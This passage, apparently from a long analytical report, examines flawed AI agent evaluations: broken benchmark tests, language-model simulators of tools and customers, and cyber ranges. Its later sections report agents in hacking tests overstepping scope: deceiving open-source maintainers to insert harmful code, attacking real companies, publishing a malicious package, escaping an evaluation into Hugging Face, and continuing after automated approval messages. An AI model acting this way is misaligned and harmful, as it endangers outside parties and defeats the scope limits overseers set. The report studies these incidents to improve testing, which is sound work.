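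OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and such a group is bound to contain a disproportionate number of problems with unfair tests. The Decoder wrongly reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark. It is a share of the 138, which comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362. But since o3 solved those consistently, any flawed tests among them are more likely to accept bad solutions than to reject good ones.

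If no correct solution could pass those 82 problems, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave little room to measure progress. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 unfair problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. On problems like this, a model that has seen the solution in training has an advantage over an equally skilled one that hasn't.

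OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks after examining the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents working under human supervision judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks), while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The 30% therefore describes the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% in the earlier audit. It may be too low, because it assumes that the 445 unflagged tasks are all sound.

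Broken tasks can also raise the score, because some tests in SWE-bench Pro are so lenient that an incomplete repair passes. The best pass rate OpenAI reports is 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those passes must have been on broken ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an earlier audit that relied partly on Claude's analysis, examined 100 randomly chosen problems and found lenient tests to be a very common fault. In one problem, the tests required a wrong solution because the project's own programmers had made a mistake, which they later corrected.

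### How the error grows with capability

Tests that reject correct solutions distort a strong agent's score more than a weak agent's. Suppose the tests for 20 of 100 tasks reject every correct solution, and the tasks each agent can solve are spread evenly across all 100. A weak agent that can solve 25 tasks passes 20 and loses 5 to flawed tests. A strong agent that can solve 95 passes 76 and loses 19. The flawed tests therefore cause 6% of the weak agent's failures and 79% of the strong agent's.

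A more capable agent may also find more strategies that the designers didn't foresee. Kirgis and colleagues treated it as a warning sign when more capable agents failed a task relatively more often than weaker ones. Evidence that this happens generally is mixed. On the corrected airline tasks, Opus 4.5 gained the most, but Opus 4.1, which had the lowest original score, gained twice as much as Sonnet 4.5.

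Following instructions carefully can also lower an agent's score. Anthropic describes a fault in some tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but agents passed only if they exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions failed, so they did worse than models that ignored the target.

### Low scores as evidence of inability

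A wrongly low score is most dangerous when a developer takes it as proof that a model lacks a harmful ability. A developer who underestimates a model's hacking ability may release it with too few safeguards. OpenAI uses test results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. In one cybersecurity evaluation that Kirgis and colleagues cite, installing missing software packages raised performance by 10%. In another, the UK's AI Security Institute found that it had been underestimating models because it counted runs that ended in a refusal as failures.

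Repeating the test doesn't compensate for an incomplete environment. If an agent fails all 100 independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its success rate in that environment is below about 3%. But if every run failed because the same software package was missing, the agent's success rate in a complete environment could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce scientific findings, show how far a score can understate a model's ability. The model first scored 42%. The grader had marked 96.12 wrong because the answer key listed 96.124991…, some tasks were ambiguous, and others depended on chance, so no agent could reproduce their results exactly. After corrections and a change to a less restrictive set of tools and prompts, the score was 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the benchmark's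 developers published the first result only about a week before they declared the test solved.

Developers often investigate a surprisingly high score, as Feldt did when his aircraft brakes worked too well. They are less likely to investigate a low score on a dangerous task, because it is the result they hoped for.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

Anthropic recommends grading what an agent produces rather than the steps it takes, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. This would not have helped in the airline case, because τ-bench already grades the final database but accepts only one version as correct. Outcome grading works only if the tester can describe every acceptable outcome. It can also hide bad conduct along the way. Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo passed about the same share of tasks in all five attempts,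 but simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy.

Another remedy is for the environment to return an explicit message when it doesn't support an action. The agent can then try something else, and the tester can count how often this happens. But the original strategy is still impossible. If the agent is told that the payments department is unavailable in this test, it may issue a voucher instead, and the tester can no longer see what it would have done at a real desk. The message also reveals to the agent that it is in a simulation. Above all, the environment can send the message only if it detects that the request is unsupported. Valid searches returned Voroshilov's badly ordered records, so no such message would have appeared.

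Human reviewers can catch faults that no one anticipated, but they are expensive and disagree with each other. Kirgis and colleagues compared their review of the 50 airline tasks with a separate one by researchers at Amazon. The two teams flagged 25 and 24 tasks, but only 20 tasks were flagged by both. AI reviewers are cheaper but less selective. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues considered about a third of those sound.

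Reviewing only failures also biases the result, because every correction then raises the score. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, instructed their AI reviewers to set aside any run that the grader had passed. Developers also have less reason to look for faults that raise their own models' scores than for faults that lower them. A researcher at Anthropic found the CORE-Bench faults that were lowering the score of Anthropic's own model. A tester can reduce this bias by giving reviewers a random mix of passes and failures without telling them how the grader scored each run.

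## Language models as simulated tools and users

Many of the gaps described so far exist because nobody wrote code for what the agent tried to do. A test-builder can avoid this by having a language model simulate the tools, as ParaAgent's environment does. The model responds to every request, but the tester then has to check whether its responses are correct.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such simulators and calls them text world models. A text world model takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state as text, such as a web page, an error message or a customer's reply.

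### One call, step by step

Suppose a refund is stuck because the customer's card has expired, and the agent asks the payments department to release it. A simulator that keeps a record of the state could handle the request in five steps.

1. The agent calls the mail tool with an address and a message.
2. A program gives the language model a description of the department, the history of the conversation, and the hidden state, meaning the facts that the agent can't see. Here these include the expired card.
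3. The model writes the department's reply, which asks for the customer's bank details.
4. The model also lists what has changed. The refund moves from "blocked" to "awaiting details", and the program updates the record.
5. The agent reads the reply, and its next call starts from the updated record.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, define the task in a similar way. From the state s, the action a and the tool's code c, the model f predicts a reply o and a list of changes D:

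(o, D) = f(s, a, c), s′ = Apply(s, D)

where s′ is the new state. Simpler simulators keep no record, and the model has to work out the current state from the conversation each time. An error in one reply can then carry over into later ones.

A simulated payments department might require a form that the real one doesn't use, which would block a valid strategy. It might lose track of the state and approve a refund it has already paid. Or it might be too helpful and release the money because the agent asked politely. None of these failures produces an error message, so they are silent, like those Voroshilov found in the Hong Kong sandbox.

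If every call the language model answers counts as modelled, the unmodelled-action rate p in the error bound Δ × (p + Tε) falls to zero. But every wrong answer adds to ε, the gap between simulated and real replies, so the bound may not shrink at all. A language model can roughly imitate a payments department, but it can't reliably reproduce how often a particular department approves requests unless someone supplies that rate.

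### ToolEmu

Using language models to simulate tools goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023 to look for dangerous mistakes by agents. GPT-4 simulated 311 tools from 36 toolkits in 144 test cases, and a language model judged whether the agent had behaved safely. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that the method takes about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours with a real sandbox.

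A simulated failure might be impossible in the real world, so Ruan and colleagues had people review the failures that ToolEmu found. The reviewers judged 68.8% of them to be real risks. The safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. If the same share of its failures were realistic, its rate of realistic failures was about 16%.

Li, Fung and colleagues call the remaining 31.2% a false positive rate. Strictly, that term means the share of safe runs that a test wrongly flags, whereas 31.2% is the share of flagged failures that were unrealistic. The distinction matters because reviewing only the failures gives no information about the runs that passed. If GPT-4 simulated a tool as more forgiving than the real one, an agent could make a dangerous mistake without visible harm, and reviewers who checked only failures would miss it.

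### How well models predict the consequences of an action

Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of simulated tools directly. They took 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments in which ordinary code determines what happens. For each call, they gave seven leading models, running without extended reasoning, the tool's code and the complete state before the call. They then compared the new state each model predicted with the one the code had produced.

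| Changes the call should cause | Calls | New state exactly right, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99% to 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22% to 50% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5% to 17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4% to 28% |

Over all 400 calls, the models were right in 32.5% to 42.3% of cases. A simulator that always reported no change would have scored 25%.

The difficulty of simulating a call depends only partly on how many changes it should cause. No model was right more than 4% of the time on calls that should cause exactly five changes, but six of the seven models did better on calls with seven or more changes than on calls with three to six. Liu and colleagues explain that the calls with many changes that models got right mostly repeat one simple change, such as marking every item in a list as read.

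Requiring an exact match understates how well the simulators would work in use. Some calls stamp a record with the current time, which a simulator can't predict from its input. Under value equivalence, a wrong timestamp is harmless if nothing in the task depends on it.

A more serious problem is that a simulator can give the correct reply but get the state wrong. For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the wrong state predictions on calls with three or more changes came with exactly the right reply. At the refund desk, the agent would read that the refund has gone through and close the case, but the record would still list the refund as blocked. If the grader checks the record, the agent fails because of the simulator's error.

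Liu and colleagues gave the models the full state each time, so the test couldn't detect whether a model loses track of earlier events. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested this by providing only the history. Each of its 1,632 items contains the earlier turns of an interaction and one final action, and the model has to predict the environment's response. The researchers obtained the correct responses by running the actions in real software. They tested 20 models, with reasoning set to high for the general-purpose ones. GPT-6 Astra got 49.57% of the items right, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.13%. For 631 items, no model predicted the response correctly.

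In one game, a player who had reached the limit on crafting objects tried to craft another, eleven turns after the event that set the limit. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the attempt would succeed, but the actual game did not allow it. An agent tested with Qwen as the simulator would get credit for an impossible move.

These errors can be hard to spot because everything that follows is consistent with them. In another item, the rules for approving requests depended on a number that had changed 49 times and never appeared in the text. Grok 4.6 used 262 instead of the correct 89, then applied all the rules properly and denied a request that the real system would have allowed.

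Simulators can also invent restrictions. Saban and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues found cases where a model made up a rule violation and blocked a valid action. This was rare in GLOBEBENCH, where models predicted an error for only 1.21% of the actions that should have succeeded. The usual fault may therefore be closer to the crafting example, where the reply looks normal but gets the details wrong.

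Average accuracy was 43.49% for actions that changed nothing and 5.10% for actions that also affected objects they didn't name. For example, cancelling an airline booking might also release a seat and refund a baggage fee. But nearly all the items with these side effects were long audits written for the benchmark, and a single wrong value made the whole answer wrong, so the 5.10% partly reflects the length of the answers.

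Distance shows a similar pattern. Accuracy fell from 42.3% to 11.4% when the deciding event lay more than 40 turns back, but the gap disappeared among items built from the same template. That comparison covers only 307 of the longer items, almost none of which reach back more than 301 turns, so it remains unclear whether distance alone causes errors over longer distances.

A model can also refuse to simulate a tool or user. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 of the 1,632 items, mostly because of safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and the grader counted these refusals as failures. The model answered about 45% of the remaining items correctly, compared with 26.35% overall, though those items may have been easier. A tester who needs simulated tools for a hacking test would have to check that the model will simulate them.

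Neither benchmark measures how errors accumulate over a whole run. Li, Wang and colleagues cite a study in which simulators trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs reached about 99% accuracy per step in structured text worlds. At that accuracy, about 18% of 20-step runs would contain at least one error if errors were independent. Such training also requires many runs in the environment that the simulator is supposed to replace.

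### Having the model write the tool instead

A language model can also write a program that simulates the tool, instead of answering each call itself. Li, Wang and colleagues describe executable code as easier to reproduce and better at enforcing rules than free text.

*MCP-Persona* uses this approach for applications such as Lark, Slack and Instagram, where testing on real accounts would expose private data. Its researchers set up test accounts on the real services, and people wrote valid calls for each tool. A language model then made faulty versions with missing fields, out-of-range values or contradictory settings. The researchers sent all the calls to the services and recorded the responses. A language model used these records, called traces, to write a Python program for each tool. The programs share a data store that they can change.

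The traces are necessary because documentation often leaves out some of a tool's limits and exactly how it handles errors. The researchers call their trace-based method highly accurate. Replaying real traces is also a way to check other kinds of environment.

The three ways of building a tool have different strengths.

| | Code written by hand | Code written by a model from traces | A model answers each call |
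|---|---|---|---|
| Work before the first test | Programming every tool | Setting up real accounts and recording calls | Writing descriptions and instructions |
| Same call in the same state | Same result | Same result | Result may differ |
| Request that nobody foresaw | Usually an error | An error or the program's guess | A plausible reply |

A test is hardest to repeat when a language model answers each of the agent's calls. The model's replies vary from run to run, and the company that provides it may change or withdraw it. Saban and colleagues therefore published all the model outputs so that others can at least recalculate the scores. These outputs don't help with testing a new agent, because it will make different calls.

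The choice of simulator can also change the size of a measured effect. *HAS-Bench* (2026) measures how much an agent gains when a person, played by a language model, takes part in its work. On a subset of 60 tasks, it changed only the model playing the person and kept the agent, the tasks and the judge the same. The success rate was higher than that of the agent working alone with all four models tested, but the gain was 11.7 percentage points with the default model and averaged 19.4 points with the other three.

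Test-builders can combine code and language models, as τ-bench does by using a language model only for the customer. At the refund desk, code could decide whether the payments department approves a request, using the real department's approval rates, and a language model could put that decision into words. The model then couldn't invent an approval, but it might still misstate the decision.

### Simulated customers and real people

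No program can supply the correct reply for a customer, so the only way to check a simulated customer is to compare it with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* makes this comparison on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Its researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers and collected three sets of conversations covering every task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

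The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. If the conversations are independent, chance could move the human figure by about four points either way, so the largest gap is probably real. But that gap is the most extreme result among many simulators, and the typical gap is smaller.

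The transcripts suggest why simulated customers are easier to serve. In one task, GPT-4o played a customer who wanted to return an air purifier. It gave a name and postcode in a full sentence, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. The person playing the same customer gave only a name and postcode, had to identify himself again after an error, wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. Overall, 29% of the messages from people had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15.3%.

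Simulated customers also react differently from real ones when something goes wrong. In one airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The human customer repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and told the agent to add bags to a different booking. An agent that never meets an impatient or confused customer in testing may handle such customers badly.

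Some simulators do not make the task easier. Four models specially trained to imitate users or sound human produced success rates below 63.6%. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions, not to greater realism. For example, one model sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent at the start of the conversation.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily simulate customers more realistically. One index scores realism from 0 to 100 by combining behaviour, task outcomes and satisfaction ratings. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, higher than the newer GPT-5 at 72.4.

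Better instructions didn't solve the problem either. GPT-5-mini was told to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and revealed less at the start, as intended. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, compared with 6% for people, and showed even less emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It also used dashes in 73% of its messages, compared with 1.7% for people, so an agent might be able to detect that the customer is simulated.

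Some of the 14-point gap may come from the people rather than the simulators. They were role-playing with nothing at stake, so they may have forgotten details that a real customer would care about. Since τ-bench accepts only one final database, a customer who forgets to ask for a window seat can make the agent fail. The researchers reduced this problem, but didn't remove it, by using GPT-5 to filter out careless role-playing. In a check, 94% of the conversations GPT-5 accepted also passed a human review.

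The tasks themselves can also favour simulated customers. Task scripts in τ²-bench include stage directions for a language model, such as "you are a mysterious person and do not want to reveal much". *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes removing these when adapting the benchmark for human participants, so that people could behave naturally. A simulated customer's manner therefore depends partly on the script, and replacing the model alone won't make it realistic.

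The people playing the customer also disagreed with τ-bench's grader about what counts as success. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. Either judgment can be wrong, because a customer can't see whether the agent entered the wrong fare in the database, and a database check doesn't measure how exhausting the agent was to deal with.

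If simulated customers raised every agent's score by the same amount, the scores could still be used to compare agents. The study can't show whether they do, because people talked to only one agent. It recommends testing agents broadly with simulated customers, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

### Do more faithful environments show more unsafe behaviour?

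Simulated people and tools that make an agent's work easier may also make the agent look safer than it is. Li, Fung and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks of agent safety and claim that those with higher fidelity "consistently report higher unsafe rates" than others that test similar risks. Their main example compares ToolEmu's unsafe rate of 23.9% with results from OpenAgentSafety, where agents use a real browser, command line and other tools inside isolated containers. Agents there behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of safety-vulnerable tasks, even when the user's request was harmless.

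These figures are not comparable. ToolEmu's is for the safest agent, while OpenAgentSafety's is a range, 50% to 86%, and counts only tasks where safety was at risk. If safety was at risk in half of all tasks, and an agent was safe in the others, an unsafe rate of 50% would be 25% across all tasks, about the same as ToolEmu's figure. The benchmarks also use different tasks, tools and definitions of harm, and appeared years apart. Removing ToolEmu's unrealistic failures, however, would widen the gap between the two figures.

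Li, Fung and colleagues also provide better evidence for their claim, from their own tests of the same 12 models on several benchmarks. Two of these, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, measure whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. On average, the models obeyed in 79% of cases in AgentDojo, which the taxonomy places in the higher-fidelity class, and 4% in InjecAgent. Differences between the models can't explain this gap, but differences between the two benchmarks' hidden instructions and tasks could.

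Other results from the same tests run counter to the claim. Grok 4.20 completed 74% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, which is in the lower fidelity class, but obeyed the hidden instructions in only 40% of cases in AgentDojo. The two benchmarks measure different risks, so these results don't refute the claim, but they show how much an unsafe rate depends on the task. Evidence about simulated tools is especially limited because only one of the 40 benchmarks, ToolEmu, uses a language model to simulate the tools, while four use containers and one uses live systems.

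A plausible reason for the pattern is that real tools may give a capable agent more ways to succeed, including at harmful things. Agents sometimes appear safe only because they fail to carry out a harmful action, which Li, Fung and colleagues, following an earlier paper, call "security by incompetence". But a simulator can also overstate risk by inventing a harm, as ToolEmu's reviewers found. To isolate the effect of fidelity, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with both simulated and real tools, and score both in the same way.

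## Cyber ranges and the world outside them

A cyber range reproduces a company's network, but real companies also depend on outside software, cloud services and people, and real attackers use all of these. A range's designers can give the agent access to the real internet, have language models simulate the internet, or leave the outside world out. At the refund desk, an agent that wrote to the payments department would reach a real clerk, a simulated one or nobody, respectively. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates the most advanced AI models, used all three approaches to test hacking agents.

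### The Last Ones, a range with a planted route

The Last Ones, one of AISI's earlier ranges, is a corporate network of about 20 machines on four subnets. Its builders planted weaknesses that form a 32-step chain, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the whole chain in 2 of 10 attempts and was the second model to do so, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

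When designers plant a route through a range, they know that the task is solvable, and they can count the steps an agent completed if it falls short. But an agent that reaches the end has shown only that it can exploit a series of weaknesses the designers put there, and a real company may not have such a series. AISI also acknowledges that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts.

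### Live internet access

In July 2026, AISI compared a new range with an existing one by running seven models a total of 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

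These runs used the real internet but a fictional company. An attacker may go after a piece of public software because the target company installs it, but a fictional company installs outside software only if its designers have arranged for that. OpenAI (2026) describes how one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to find out whether a machine in the range was fetching updates from outside, and adds that none of the model's unsanctioned actions was necessary for the task. Such actions can harm strangers, but the test does not model the effect they might have on a real target company.

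### How often each model went outside

Anthropic's Mythos 5 had 43 of the 122 runs and took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. GPT-5.6 Sol had 35 runs and took the other two actions in a single run, so the remaining nine runs with unsanctioned actions must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
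| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The models worked on the same two ranges, so the unmodelled-action rate, p, depends on the agent as well as the environment. If only these actions are counted, the treatment of the outside world could shift Mythos 5's success rate by up to 21 percentage points under the p × Δ bound, but Sol's by at most three.

If the two models had the same underlying rate and the runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The zero count for the other five models is weaker evidence than it looks. If they had equal shares of the 44 runs, each had about nine, and a model with Mythos 5's rate would take no unsanctioned action in nine runs about 12% of the time.

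The runs were not independent, because testers can reset a simulated network before each run but cannot reset the internet. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Sol's one run in the table involved access that another company's agent had left in public, so its count might have been zero if it had been tested alone.

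In some runs, a faulty prompt also gave the agent the false impression that no solution existed within the permitted scope, which may have affected the comparison. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. Those runs therefore tested what an agent does when every permitted route looks closed, rather than its hacking ability. If Mythos 5 received the faulty prompt more often than Sol did, some of the difference between them comes from the prompt.

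The fault does not explain every case, because some agents went outside the range even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. In every run, the prompt also lacked instructions on what the agents could and couldn't do with the internet, though it listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. AISI says such instructions had not clearly been necessary with earlier models.

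AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the activity began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. If the agents had used the internet less conspicuously, it might have recorded their runs as ordinary successes and failures, with a p of zero. It is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it missed.

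### Ranges that were online by mistake

That same summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed tests that should have been offline but were not. OpenAI's case involved Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Irregular told the agents that they had no internet access, but a set-up error gave them access. In one test, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real domain. The model broke into the real website, apparently believing it was part of the exercise.

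Anthropic reports four incidents, across seven runs, in evaluations built by a single outside partner. The prompts again said there was no internet access, and none specified which systems were in scope. In four runs of one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was a legitimate target because the name matched and the company was reachable from the exercise network. When Anthropic reran parts of these transcripts with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

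The name of a fictional company is an arbitrary choice, an implementation aspect in Jakobi's terms, and it does no harm while the environment is closed. Once the environment is online, the name may also belong to a real business, which the agent could then attack. A designer can prevent this by using a name that nobody can register, although such a name may look artificial.

When an agent breaks into the wrong company, the tester also learns nothing about whether it could have completed the exercise. The agent's task in these tests is to retrieve a piece of secret information, known as a flag, from the fictional target, and the real website doesn't have it. A grader that checks only for the flag would record a long and successful attack on a real company as an ordinary failure.

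Such runs can be hard to find afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, found no others of similar severity.

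Six runs in 141,000 is a much smaller share than AISI's 10 in 122, but the two figures measure different things. Many of Anthropic's runs may never have used the internet, and Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real systems, whereas AISI counted any unsanctioned action. AISI also chose a hard task and, in some runs, made it look impossible.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. But after further experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic replayed that run with stronger signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but still took offensive actions,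 and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The false statement in the prompt therefore only partly explains the incidents.

AI agents may escape a cyber range even when it has no faulty connection. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI responded by building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring its models' reasoning.

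### AISI's changes to its tests

After the July incident, AISI began building into its cyber ranges the fine-grained network controls it already used in all its other evaluations. Testers now have to justify internet access instead of getting it by default. The controls could, for example, let an agent download tools from approved sites but reach nothing else. That would preserve the main use of the connection while putting most possible victims out of reach.

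AISI is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. This gives the ranges an acceptor in Zeigler's sense, which they lacked in July. Additional checks will address the faulty prompt by verifying that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

Blocking an action protects outsiders, but it prevents the tester from learning whether the run would have succeeded. The tester still learns that the agent tried to leave, and can calculate p. If the tester lets the agent continue after a block, the score applies only to a world in which that route is closed.

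AISI published an update on the security changes on 1 October, and described some of the work as still to be done.

### A simulated internet

AISI also built a test to safely observe what an agent does after going outside the cyber range, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). AISI placed Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model at the time, in a simulation of a difficult hacking test. Earlier attempts at the task had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra could not reach any real network or software project. Language models answered every tool call, simulating both the hacking exercise and the internet, including public software projects and the developers who maintain them.

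The test measured how often the agent carried out a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on outside software that the target might use. Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to AISI's final results as reported by Help Net Security. As in July, the filters against dangerous activity were off.

OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks before AISI's account, gives a different figure. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

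The 29.2% cannot be a recount of the same 499 runs, because 145 runs would be 29.1% and 146 would be 29.3%. A stricter definition doesn't explain the gap either, since counting only complete attacks should lower the rate. The two figures must therefore come from different sets of runs. AISI may have changed the scenarios, tested another version of the model, or reported a selection of runs, but neither account gives the reason. The system card mentions a subset of runs that were more likely to produce out-of-scope behaviour, and the rate for such a subset would be higher.

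These percentages don't measure how often Astra misbehaves in general. Comparisons within one set of runs are more informative. Astra completed attacks more often than Sol under AISI's final design, and a clearer rule reduced Astra's rate by a factor of 30 in the earlier runs. The Help Net Security headline, that Astra attacked "despite being told not to", is accurate for a few runs with the explicit rule, but not for the 29.2%, which the article reports before describing the rewritten instructions.

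Even a 0.4% rate matters to someone who runs many tests. If it held across 122 independent runs, the number AISI ran in July, the chance of at least one attack would be about 39%. A clearer prompt would probably have prevented most of the July actions, but AISI would still have needed the network controls.

The simulation gives better evidence about what Astra attempts than about what it can accomplish. An attack counts as complete in this test when a language model playing a developer accepts the harmful code, or one playing a computer system reports success. In July, a real maintainer refused. Simulated people are often easier to deal with than real ones, as the comparison of simulated and human customers in τ-bench showed, so the test may overstate how often attempts succeed. The simulator also affects what Astra attempts to some extent, because an agent that meets a suspicious developer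 early may give up.

According to the system card, Astra tried to ask the user for permission before certain actions in 81% of cases. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The simulation had no supervisor to answer, and Astra received an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. In 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only such messages, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that they were automated.

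The automated message is realistic for an unattended test but a poor model of a workplace, where a manager would probably refuse. AISI could test how much this matters by having a simulated supervisor say no in half of the runs. If Astra then stopped, its attacks would depend on a lack of supervision, and the 29.2% would apply only to settings where nobody answers. If it continued, the finding would be much more serious.

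GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model with results from both the live internet and this simulation. It took unsanctioned action in 1 of 35 live runs and completed an attack in 6.3% of simulated runs. These figures are compatible only because the live sample is so small that its result is consistent with any true rate from about 0.1% to 15%. The two tests also measured different outcomes.

Anthropic has built a similar test based on its own incidents, a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Because the exercise has no permitted solution, high rates are expected, and the difference between the models is more informative than either figure. A major limit of both AISI's test and Anthropic's is that an agent may attack because it recognises the simulation.

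Both developers of these tests started from a past incident. AISI considers information from earlier incidents valuable for this work, but notes that a full assessment also requires finding failures that no model has yet shown. Anthropic acknowledges that before its incidents it had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. A language model can simulate a reply to almost any action, but someone still has to think of the situation in which the agent might take it.

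### Zero Energy, a company with nothing around it

AISI's later range, Zero Energy, does not simulate the outside world. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps all its systems on its own premises. The company has separate Windows networks for corporate work, management and research. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The range's protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no account on it, and has to gain administrative control of the research network.

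Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, still solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Because the Astra results cover only completed runs, the true success rate would be lower if agents that got stuck were more likely to have their runs cut short.

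Success in Zero Energy shows more than success in The Last Ones, because the agent had to find weaknesses the designers did not know about in a network they had tried to protect. AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in any of its earlier ranges.

Failure is harder to interpret when nobody has deliberately built a route into the network. If every model had failed, the network might have been impossible to break into, and the result would have been little evidence of any model's ability. Astra's success shows that at least one route existed, and Sol didn't find it with the tools, time and budget it had.

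The range also includes defensive tools, which fills one of the three gaps AISI had identified in its earlier ranges. It still has no active defenders, and an alert that nobody responds to still has no consequences. Because the range differs from a real company in these and other ways, its results support only some conclusions.

| Missing or wrong in the range | What the result still shows | What it does not show |
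|---|---|---|
| No human or AI defenders | Both Astra models can get past automated protection | They can avoid detection by a security team, or finish before it reacts |
| Some Windows protections switched off | They can take over a network without those protections | They can take over one that has them |
| No security updates from September 2026 onwards | They can break into a network at that patch level | They can break into one that is fully up to date |
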